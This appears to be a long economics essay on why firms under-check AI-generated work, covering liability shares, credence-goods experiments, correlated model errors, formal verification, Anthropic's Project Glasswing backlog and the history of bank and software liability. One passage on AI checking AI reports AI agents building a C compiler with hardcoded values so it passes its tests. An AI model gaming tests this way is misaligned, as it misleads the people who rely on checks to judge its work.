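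A software vendor's flaws mostly hurt other people, but many deployers use AI work themselves. If a shop orders coats based on an AI sales forecast that turns out to be too high, it is left with the unsold stock. Its share of the loss is close to 1, so the main explanation for insecure software, that the losses fall mostly on others, doesn't apply. The shop may still check too little, either because it misjudges the risk, as Maersk probably did, or because the employee who skips the check isn't the one who loses the money.

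When the deployer passes the work to a client, the two can bargain over checking, and a client who discovers an error can demand a refund or go elsewhere. A stranger to that deal, such as a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects, has none of these options and is in much the same position as the people in Equifax's files.

An error can hurt different people depending on its direction. Suppose the bank's routine for late-payment interest is off by $3 for each of 200,000 customers. The bank loses $600,000 if the routine undercharges, whereas overcharging takes the same amount from customers, and the bank keeps it unless somebody notices. The bank has a strong reason to look only for undercharging, but a test on accounts where it knows the right answer would catch both errors, so in cases like this a deployer's self-interest also protects outsiders.

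### Nobody is hunting for the error

An attacker looks for a flaw and exploits it as often as it is profitable, whereas most errors in AI work do harm only when someone happens to rely on the part that is wrong. Suppose an unusual combination of inputs triggers a fault by chance once in 10,000 uses, and the fault costs $5,000 each time. In a system used 2,000 times a year, it costs an average of $1,000 a year. An attacker who triggered it every day would do more than $1.8 million of damage a year. Without attackers, many errors aren't worth much effort to find, so a low level of checking may be right.

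However, attackers also show defenders what to fix. Moore and Anderson describe a study of fake banking websites in which criminals found weak targets far faster than defenders could deal with them. In security, it can be sensible to wait for an attack to reveal the weak point, but waiting works less well for AI work. A wrong figure in a report can go unnoticed for years, and the firm may take the lack of complaints as a sign that its checking is good enough.

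There are exceptions. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in a brief, as they did in the Delaware case, and attackers search AI-written code for flaws, as they do with any other code.

### Errors that never come to light

Some errors, such as code that won't run, are obvious at once. Errors in pension advice may take decades to show. If a consultant's report leads a government to choose the worse of two policies, the error may never show, because nobody sees how the other policy would have turned out.

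The chance of discovery affects how much a deployer expects to pay. In the earlier example, a $20 check was worth buying for a deployer that bore at least 22% of the loss. Suppose the deployer must pay for the whole loss whenever someone traces an error to it, but only one error in ten is traced. It then expects to bear 10% of the loss, so it skips the check.

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge clothes before buying them and wine after drinking it. With a credence good, the buyer can't judge the quality even after using it. A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give repairs, medical treatment and software as examples. A consultant's report fits the description even better than software does, because some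 software buyers eventually learn from a break-in that their product was insecure.

Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 students to find out what makes such markets work. The students played for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. In each round a buyer was equally likely to need a cheap service or an expensive one, and only the seller learned which. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points to provide and the expensive one 6. A service was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved his problem and nothing otherwise. Sellers posted a price for each service, and anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. A dishonest seller could provide the cheap service every time and charge for the expensive one.

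The researchers tried every combination of four conditions:

- Liability: the seller had to provide a service that solved the problem.
- Verifiability: the buyer could see which service he had received, so the seller had to charge the price for that service.
- Reputation: buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: buyers could choose among the four sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability alone should have made the market work well. The table shows the actual results, with gains measured against not trading at all. The last column covers buyers who traded and needed the expensive service.

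| Condition added | Buyers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Got the cheap service when they needed the expensive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |

Verifiability failed because of the prices sellers chose. The most common pair was 6 points for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which gave a profit of 4 on the cheap service and only 2 on the expensive one, so a seller who charged honestly still earned more by giving everyone the cheap service. Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers but did not improve the service. Verifiability, reputation and competition together achieved 46% of the possible gains, the best result without liability.

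For AI work, this suggests that showing buyers which checks a deployer ran will do little good if unchecked work is more profitable. The liability result is harder to apply, because liability in the experiment made inadequate service impossible. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a perfectly enforced guarantee, which is much stronger than the threat of a lawsuit. Dulleck and colleagues point out that courts often can't establish whether a service worked, and that the outcome may also depend on the buyer's behaviour.

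In other respects, the experiment was easier on buyers than many markets for AI work would be. Buyers learned after each round whether the service had solved their problem. Sellers knew which service was right without paying to find out, while a deployer has to pay to check whether its work is wrong. But even when none of the four conditions applied, 27% of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds. Some deployers will presumably also check their work, whatever their share of the loss.

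In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran single-round versions of the game with people recruited online and with an AI model from 2024. As before, liability helped in the human markets and verifiability did not. When AI models played both sides without liability, no buyer bought anything. AI sellers earned more than human ones, at the buyers' expense. But the markets became very efficient, even without liability, when people could choose an AI seller's goal and buyers could see that choice. Buyers could trust this information because the experimenter reported it, whereas a real deployer would need another way to be believed.

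### One patch or a million checks

A vendor can repair every copy of a program with one patch. Suppose a flaw costs $50,000 to find and fix, and fixing it saves each of a million customers $5. The vendor will fix it if it bears at least 1% of the loss. A deployer that produces a million separate pieces of AI work has to check each one, and will pay for the $20 check only if it bears at least 22% of the loss. For the same share of the loss, a deployer is therefore more likely to neglect checking than a vendor is to neglect fixing a flaw. AI-written software is an exception because the vendor can patch every copy, as with any other program.

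Errors in separate pieces of AI work may still share a cause, because many deployers use the same few models. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on mortgage applications, posed each question twice with different sets of documents. When Google's Gemini got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. For other models the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. A deployer that finds one mistake therefore has a good idea where to look for more, and the developer might be able to correct the fault for everyone in its next model.

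Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

More recent models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, without web access. The models averaged about 75%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 84% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%. Some of the shared errors arose because a few questions were ambiguous or relied on documents the models didn't have, rather than because the models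 held the same false belief about the law.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI products on 32 real patient cases, most of which included X-rays or scans. All seven failed 11 cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the products chose the same wrong answer, so a patient who asks a second AI product may get the same mistake again. But the researchers picked cases they expected AI systems to fail. Across all 32 cases, pairs of products both passed or both failed 74% of the time, not far above the 67% expected by chance.

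People share mistakes as well. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Programs written by AI agents from several companies made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

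AI models may share more errors than people do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

It isn't clear whether better models will make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that code from stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Even so, about two-thirds of the pairs of programs in that study failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and slightly more did so on unusual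 inputs. The choice of models matters too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models and found that the pairs with the least similar writing shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the pairs with the most similar writing.

Shared errors can do particular harm to third parties, such as job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some were no doubt unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on a different result from the next firm's model.

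They also mean that one firm's check could help many others, but the firm gains nothing by warning them and may embarrass itself. Firms also cannot assume that a second model will find what the first one missed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between AI judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

### Where to expect the largest shortfall

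Checking is most likely to fall short where errors harm third parties and stay hidden. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these arguments, not a measurement.

| Kind of AI work | Who is hurt | How soon errors show | Expected shortfall in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast for the firm's own use | The deployer | Within months | Small |
| Software for sale: faults that stop it working | Customers, then the vendor | At once | Small |
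| Court filing | The client and the other side | Often within weeks, because opponents look | Small to moderate |
| Medical advice | The patient | Days to years | Moderate to large |
| Software for sale: security flaws | Customers and the people whose data they hold | When an attacker finds them, perhaps after years | Large |
| Consultant's report on public policy | The client and the people the policy affects | Often never | Large |
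| Screening of job applicants | Rejected applicants, and the employer a little | Almost never | Largest |

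## Does cheap automated checking solve the problem?

Deployers skip worthwhile checks partly because checks are expensive. In the earlier example, a deployer would buy a $20 check only if it bore at least 22% of the loss. If software could do the same check for 20 cents, it would need to bear only 0.2%, and nearly every deployer bears that much. Cheap checking could therefore remove most of the shortfall in checking without changing who pays for mistakes.

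### Proofs that used to cost more than the bugs

Formal verification is the most ambitious form of automated checking. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that programmers rarely prove their software correct because, for most systems, the proof costs more than the bugs it would remove. He adds that users bear the cost of the bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for a proof.

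His example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, the proof costs $4 million. A vendor that bears a tenth of the loss from bugs would pay for the proof only if it prevented at least $40 million of expected damage. If AI cut the cost of the proof to $40,000, that threshold would fall to $400,000.

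Kleppmann expects AI to cause such a fall, because language models are getting good at writing proofs. A model may invent a step, but the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that needs no human time, so the assumption behind Catalini and colleagues' cost formula doesn't apply to this kind of checking.

Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, wants proof to become the standard check on AI-written code. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he describes an experiment with zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. An AI agent rewrote zlib in Lean with little human help, and the new version passed zlib's tests. The agent then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result gives back exactly the same data. De Moura has an interest in Lean's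 success, but anyone can run the proof through the checker.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude, in work with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Claude sometimes had to patch bugs before a proof would go through. Nobody could have afforded proofs for this many libraries at seL4's price, though the properties proved are much narrower than full correctness.

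### What a proof leaves open

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. For example, a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the zlib theorem, because "decompressing" an unchanged file gives back the original. The real program passed tests that such a program would fail, so the tests are still useful. The theorem also covers only files that the program itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send it a file built to cause trouble.

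The proofs for the 123 libraries have limits of this kind. One of them shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't show that the library gives the right answers.

Even experts get this wrong. De Moura mentions a team that set out to verify Rabia, a method for getting several computers to agree on a result. The team found that an earlier formal verification of Rabia contained an inconsistency, which two separate tools had missed.

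Writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof, as Kleppmann points out, and for the bank's late-payment routine it might take an afternoon. But someone still has to check the specification against the loan contracts. If it charges interest from too early a date, the AI will prove that the code matches the specification, and the bank will still overcharge every customer who pays late. For a report on welfare policy or a choice between job applicants, nobody knows how to write a complete specification. Automated proofs therefore help least with the kinds of work where the shortfall in checking is probably largest.

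### What happened when finding flaws became cheap

Proof is still rare, but finding flaws with AI is already cheap and common. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

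The open-source scans show where a backlog forms. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
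| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the candidates never reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step". It has sent 3,225 reports without that review, including some to maintainers who asked for all findings.

Some security researchers distrust these figures. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck later compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, about a third of the 629 on the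 dashboard, and compares them with all 37,966 candidates.

That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The ledger is probably also out of date, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. Garrity himself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it is to some extent a competitor.

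His criticism of the quality of the findings is stronger. Anthropic says the outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes real flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. More than a quarter of the 7,349 findings in the ledger are now marked as duplicates or withdrawn. A maintainer who receives a duplicate spends time on it and gets nothing in return.

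### Why so few flaws were patched

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some projects had fixed flaws without announcing the fixes. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The November figures allow a rough test of the first reason. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some will have turned out to be duplicates or not worth fixing, but how recent the reports are can no longer explain most of the backlog.

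Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, has been overloaded by vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessing one report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. At first, many AI-generated reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. In February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports have since become much better, but this has made the work harder, because a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously false one.

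Glasswing sent curl 45 reports. By early November, Stenberg had dealt with 25 of the first 34. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) and VulnCheck, he rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all low-severity. If each report took four hours, he spent 100 hours to confirm six minor flaws, or nearly 17 hours per flaw. Experts had searched curl's code for years, so a neglected project would probably have more serious flaws to find. It might also have nobody to assess the reports.

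Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to assess, before any repairs. The price of a check in the earlier examples has to cover all of this work, and AI has made only the scan cheap.

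Firms that scan their own code have fixed many more flaws than open-source maintainers have. According to Anthropic, business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. These firms pay their engineers, can change their own code without asking anyone and suffer if it fails. An open-source maintainer is often a volunteer whose work mostly benefits strangers. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters most, and we don't know how many flaws the business customers left unpatched. But it suggests that the backlog isn't only due to flaws being hard to fix.

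Over a few months, the shortage of maintainers matters more than the lack of pay, because a newcomer needs time to learn the code. Over several years the two are much the same problem, since projects have too few maintainers largely because the companies that depend on them have never had to pay for any.

### A flood of patches

A flaw that becomes public normally gets a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares a slightly lower count of 97,664 with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Glasswing itself accounts for only about 0.5% of it.

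Attackers have not kept pace with the discoveries. Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while CISA's list of flaws under attack grew 37% faster than before (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had used. Before June, its releases covered about 100 flaws a month. If attackers are now less likely to use any given flaw, a firm may be right to leave more flaws unpatched. But VulnCheck puts the exploited share at a steady rate of about 1.4%, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too.

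The firm still has to work out which flaws are dangerous, and it has less time. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and attack anyone who hasn't installed them (Greig (2026), in *Google*). Organisations were already slow, fully fixing only about a quarter of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025.

The surge in newly found flaws may not last. Talos expects it to level off once AI has checked the old code, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, already sees signs of a peak. If they are right, the industry had an expensive 2026 finding decades-old flaws, and software will be safer as a result. New AI-written code will add more flaws, but its developers can scan it before release.

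A firm with a lot to lose from software flaws will pay to fix them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. If each contractor costs $150,000 a year, the total is $150 million a year. The bank bears much of the loss when its systems fail, so the economic argument would predict this kind of spending.

Hurried repairs can also disrupt systems. Between 12 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and bank executives told Congress something similar. But of the nine outages examined in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), only the NSA's had an explicit link to a security patch, which slowed the agency's classified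 internal network. The FAA's problem apparently started with a new router in Arkansas, and Workday's with a backup site that wrote to live databases.

*‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector thinks the timing was mostly coincidence and says large outages have become rarer since about 2022. But Downdetector's data can't show what caused an outage, and most of the companies have published few details. Vasant Dhar of New York University told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). One confirmed case in nine is weak evidence that hurried patching is causing failures on a large scale.

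### Paying for the repairs

Shared code is a standard case for collective funding. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and saves each of a million websites $1. The repair is worth $1 million in total, but no single website would pay for it. PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, depends on a few volunteers in their free time. Serious flaws in PHP caused a global scramble in October. Afterward, Quintin (2026) argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should give such projects both money and people.

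In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source security, after an earlier $4 million, according to SecurityWeek. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and finding designs that rule out whole classes of flaws (TNW, 2026).

The sum is sizable compared with the backlog. At four hours per finding and $100 an hour, assessing all 37,966 of Glasswing's open-source candidates would cost about $15 million. But the fund provides credits for using Claude, which don't give maintainers an income. The credits will relieve maintainers only if AI can take over assessing the findings as well as searching for them. The fund also benefits Anthropic by getting more people to use its product, although Anthropic has good reason to help maintainers because it has added so much to their work.

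The fund is too new to judge by results. The main reason to think that cash would work better is that firms with paid engineers patched their own code quickly. Even 1% of the contractor bill in the Bank of America example above would pay for ten full-time maintainers. But a bank that hired them would also be paying for its competitors' security. Governments have a better reason to pay, because taxpayers as a group use the software.

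Public funding could produce a patch but couldn't make anyone install it, as the neglect of Apache's free updates shows. A subsidy for PHP protects the millions of websites that use it, but public funding would do nothing for work that isn't shared, such as a consultant's report whose footnotes only the client needs checked.

### When AI can check AI

The remaining option is to have AI do the assessing too. This works best when the answer can be checked without relying on an AI model's opinion. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and if an AI system reports that a certain file crashes a program, anyone can test the report by opening the file. This may be why the outside firms confirmed 94% of the Glasswing candidates as real.

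AI is much worse at judging whether a flaw matters, which nobody can settle by running the program. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. They therefore disagreed on at least 40% of the findings. Maintainers might play down flaws in their own code, but Stenberg's results at curl suggest that most of the error was Claude's.

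AI-generated patches also need checking. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by two security companies showing that such patches can introduce new flaws.

De Moura argues that whatever checks the code must be independent of the AI that wrote it. Tests can't catch a wrong assumption that they share with the code, and an AI can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. His example is a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that AI agents built in two weeks for under $20,000. It contains fixed values put there to pass its tests.

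A second AI model is only a partly independent check on the first, because AI models tend to share errors even when different companies built them. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes that people make but only half of those that another AI makes. If the other AI makes 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs, a deployer that tested the reviewer on human work would expect it to miss two of them, but it would miss ten.

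A weak check that costs almost nothing is still worth having, but it can displace a better one. In the earlier example, 2% of outputs are wrong, each error costs $5,000, and a $20 human check catches 90% of errors. Suppose a 20-cent AI check is added that catches half of the errors, and the human check would catch 90% of those it misses. The deployer pays for checking and bears 30% of the loss.

| Checks the deployer buys | Cost of checking | Expected loss per output | Cost to the deployer | Cost to society |
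|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | $20.00 | $10.00 | $23.00 | $30.00 |
| AI only | $0.20 | $50.00 | $15.20 | $50.20 |
| Both | $20.20 | $5.00 | $21.70 | $25.20 |

Before the AI check existed, this deployer would have bought the human check. Now it buys only the AI check, which saves it $7.80 per output and costs society an extra $20.20. Buying both checks would be best for society. If the AI check were as good as the human one, buying it alone would be even better, at a total cost of $10.20.

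Something like this may have happened at the software company that doubled its output. AI review spread there while human review declined, but the company's records don't show which errors its AI reviewers miss. In the example, adding the AI check reduces the loss that the human check prevents from $90 to $45. A deployer would then pay for both checks only if it bore at least 44% of the loss, twice the share that was previously enough for it to pay for the human check.

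## What happened when the law made someone pay for insecurity?

The law partly determines how much of a loss a firm bears, and courts and lawmakers have sometimes changed that share. The best-known case concerns cash machines.

### Who paid for phantom withdrawals

Dorothy Judd sued Citibank over cash-machine withdrawals she said she had not made. Citibank argued that she must have made them because its systems were infallible. The judge ruled that this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her, as Anderson recounts in *Liability and Computer Security*. The Federal Reserve then required American banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was cheating.

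In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, a customer who disputed a withdrawal had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to its computers. British banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card. One police constable came home from holiday to find six withdrawals he didn't recognise, totalling £460. After he complained, a court convicted him of attempting to obtain money by deception. The trial revealed that the bank had investigated none of its other 150 to 200 disputed transactions.

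A bank that dismisses complaints loses its best source of information about its own faults. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes a clerk who issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe the customer and found the thief only because he confessed. In June 1992 a British minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash-machine transactions, or one in 1.5 million. Hundreds of customers then took the banks to court, and under that pressure the official estimate of the error rate rose in stages to one in 34,000.

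British banks nevertheless bought more security equipment than American banks. They used security modules, tamper-resistant devices that keep PINs secret even from a bank's own programmers. In the United States, only 300 of at least 1,000 processing centres had installed them by late 1990, and most banks protected PINs with ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the devices mainly so they could point to them when fighting customers' claims. Most fraud came from blunders and poor management, which the devices did little to prevent. American banks in risky areas such as New York and Los Angeles bought cameras, which could help settle who had made a withdrawal.

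This is good evidence of how a bank that doesn't pay for fraud can lose track of it, but weak evidence of how much the law mattered. Anderson later wrote that American banks suffered much less fraud, but he gave no figures, and in 1993 he had called the losses "rather hard to quantify". His survey relied on interviews with former bank employees and criminals and on statements from victims, and he was advising the customers who were suing the British banks. The comparison also covers only four countries, which differed in more than their rules on proof. Italy, for example, had the worst card forgery, at almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover, which Anderson blamed on fake cash machines and real ones with no live connection to the bank, rather than on the law.

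The usual explanation, moral hazard, also came late. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls that the low American spending still puzzled him in 1994 and that Varian suggested moral hazard to him in 2000. The idea wasn't wholly new, since the 1993 paper had warned that staff would steal if they knew they were unlikely to be caught. But nobody had predicted the difference between the countries and then looked for it.

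### What Britain's later rules showed

Later changes in Britain suggest that who bears the burden of proof matters less than what evidence is enough to meet it. By 1994 a code of banking practice formally put the burden on the banks, but they considered it met once they stated that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at the time. From 2004, when chip cards arrived, the cardholder bore the cost of a disputed payment if someone had used the PIN, and the shop bore it otherwise, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. By 2008 the code excused customers from liability unless they had been fraudulent or careless. But it set no minimum security for the banks' own systems, which a spokesman for the banks called a commercial matter for each bank (Virus Bulletin, *Users divided about customer liability for online fraud losses*, 2008).

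The rule became law in *The Payment Services Regulations 2009*, which require the bank to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment and that no technical fault affected it. According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers (2009), the use of a PIN is no longer enough by itself, as it had been under most electronic banking agreements.

Even then, a bank can only prove what its systems record. *Security Protocols and Evidence*, a talk about payment systems, argues that chip cards do not produce reliable evidence in practice, so customers can be blamed for fraud and banks can refund false claims. Comparing fraud totals from before and after 2009 would not show the law's effect, because chip cards had changed the opportunities for fraud only a few years earlier.

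Moore's more recent *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* compares many kinds of fraud within one country, sorting the losses that Americans reported to the FBI by whether banks and other intermediaries usually have to bear them. In 2023, losses were $628 million where intermediaries were usually liable, down 31% since 2021, and $11.5 billion where they were not, up 72%. Moore argues that banks work hard to stop the frauds they pay for, so criminals move to the others. PayPal closed his own complaint about a $789.99 scam after 18 minutes because he had made the payment himself.

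The two groups of fraud differ in other ways, though. In many of the frauds for which banks aren't liable, a con artist persuades the customer to make the payment, which may be harder for a bank to detect than the use of a stolen card. Victims who get a refund from their bank also have less reason to report the loss to the FBI. Moore's figures support the same conclusion as the cash-machine case, but some of the gap would probably exist regardless of the law.

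### Why software vendors rarely pay

American courts hear claims when faulty code injures someone. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites cases about a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart, a truck that stalled in an intersection and a baby monitor whose alarm failed. But when the only loss is money, vendors face almost no liability.

The main reason is the economic loss rule. Under this rule, someone who carelessly costs others money, without injuring anyone or damaging property, generally owes them nothing. Courts justify the rule between strangers on the grounds that financial losses can spread so far that a moment's carelessness could bankrupt a firm. Between a buyer and a seller, they expect the contract to settle who pays if the product fails. Most software that doesn't control a machine can only cause financial losses, such as lost data or a halted business,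 so the rule covers nearly everything that can go wrong with it.

The rule varies between states. After the breach at Target, a court reviewed the versions in eleven states and found that six did not automatically block the claims. Vendors therefore also protect themselves with their licences, which commonly disclaim any promise of quality and limit what the customer can recover. Buyers are told to protect themselves by contract, but vendors write these terms, and courts routinely enforce them even when the customer had no chance to negotiate.

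A customer who gets past both obstacles still has to prove that the vendor's mistake caused the loss. The family in the baby monitor case lost because its expert evidence about the software was inadequate. After a break-in, the vendor can also blame the attacker, the customer's badly configured firewall or a patch that the customer never installed. Anderson noted that vendors charged a substantial fee to send a technician to install an upgrade, so most customers installed it themselves and lost much of their ability to sue if the upgrade corrupted their files.

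American agencies have penalised some companies for poor security, but that doesn't compensate the people who lost money.

### The American plan to change this

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, proposed a law that would have made companies that assemble finished software or hardware liable for damage from attacks exploiting known, unpatched flaws. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for broader legislation to make vendors liable for insecure products, with a safe harbour to protect vendors from lawsuits if they followed approved practices.

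Congress had passed no such law by November 2025, when Musser published his article, and the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in one. In June 2025 the administration revoked much of a Biden order that imposed security requirements on federal contractors, saying the order put compliance checklists ahead of real security. Musser thought only another major cyberattack on the government would show whether the administration might change its mind.

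The United States had not tried general vendor liability by the start of 2026. Britain's government had rejected a similar recommendation from a House of Lords committee years earlier, as Schneier recounts in *Information Security and Liabilities*, while the European Union has adopted a product liability directive that covers software. Most of the debate about the effects of such a law has to rely on theory.

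### Paying for losses, paying for patches, or setting standards

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. Under patch liability, the vendor pays some or all of users' costs of installing patches. Under security standards, the government requires the vendor to meet a set level of security before releasing the software.

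Standards work best when zero-day attacks are rare, because vendors then have too little incentive of their own to make their software secure. When zero-day attacks are common and patching is cheap, the best policy is to make the vendor pay part of the patching cost. Loss liability mostly makes society worse off, according to the summary in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*. But August and Tunca find that it can raise both security and welfare if zero-day attacks are likely enough and the vendor has time to improve its product.

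Loss liability can fail because it changes the price. Suppose 100 large firms would each pay $500 for a program and 1,000 small firms would each pay $50. Attacks don't harm the small firms, but they spread through the small firms' machines and cost each large firm an average of $200. Without the small firms there would be no attacks. A vendor that bears none of the loss will charge $50 and sell to everyone, because that earns $55,000, while selling only to the large firms at $500 earns $50,000. The software is then worth $80,000 to society after subtracting the large firms' losses.

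If the vendor has to compensate the large firms, selling to everyone earns it only $35,000, so it will raise the price to $500 and sell only to the large firms. The attacks stop, but the small firms lose a program that was worth far more to them than the damage they caused, and the benefit to society falls to $50,000.

A law that also made the vendor pay for attacks after a patch was available would create another problem by weakening firms' incentive to patch. In the earlier patching example, 32% of the firms chose to stay unpatched, at an average cost of $842 per firm. If the vendor compensates every victim in full, no firm has a reason to patch, so every firm suffers an attack and the average loss is $5,000, almost six times as much.

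If the vendor instead pays a third of the cost of patching, the unpatched share falls to 26%, the best level in that example. If the vendor paid the whole cost, every firm would patch, which is more patching than is best. In the version of the example where attacks also harm outsiders, the best level is 8%, and the vendor would have to pay about 93% of the cost to reach it.

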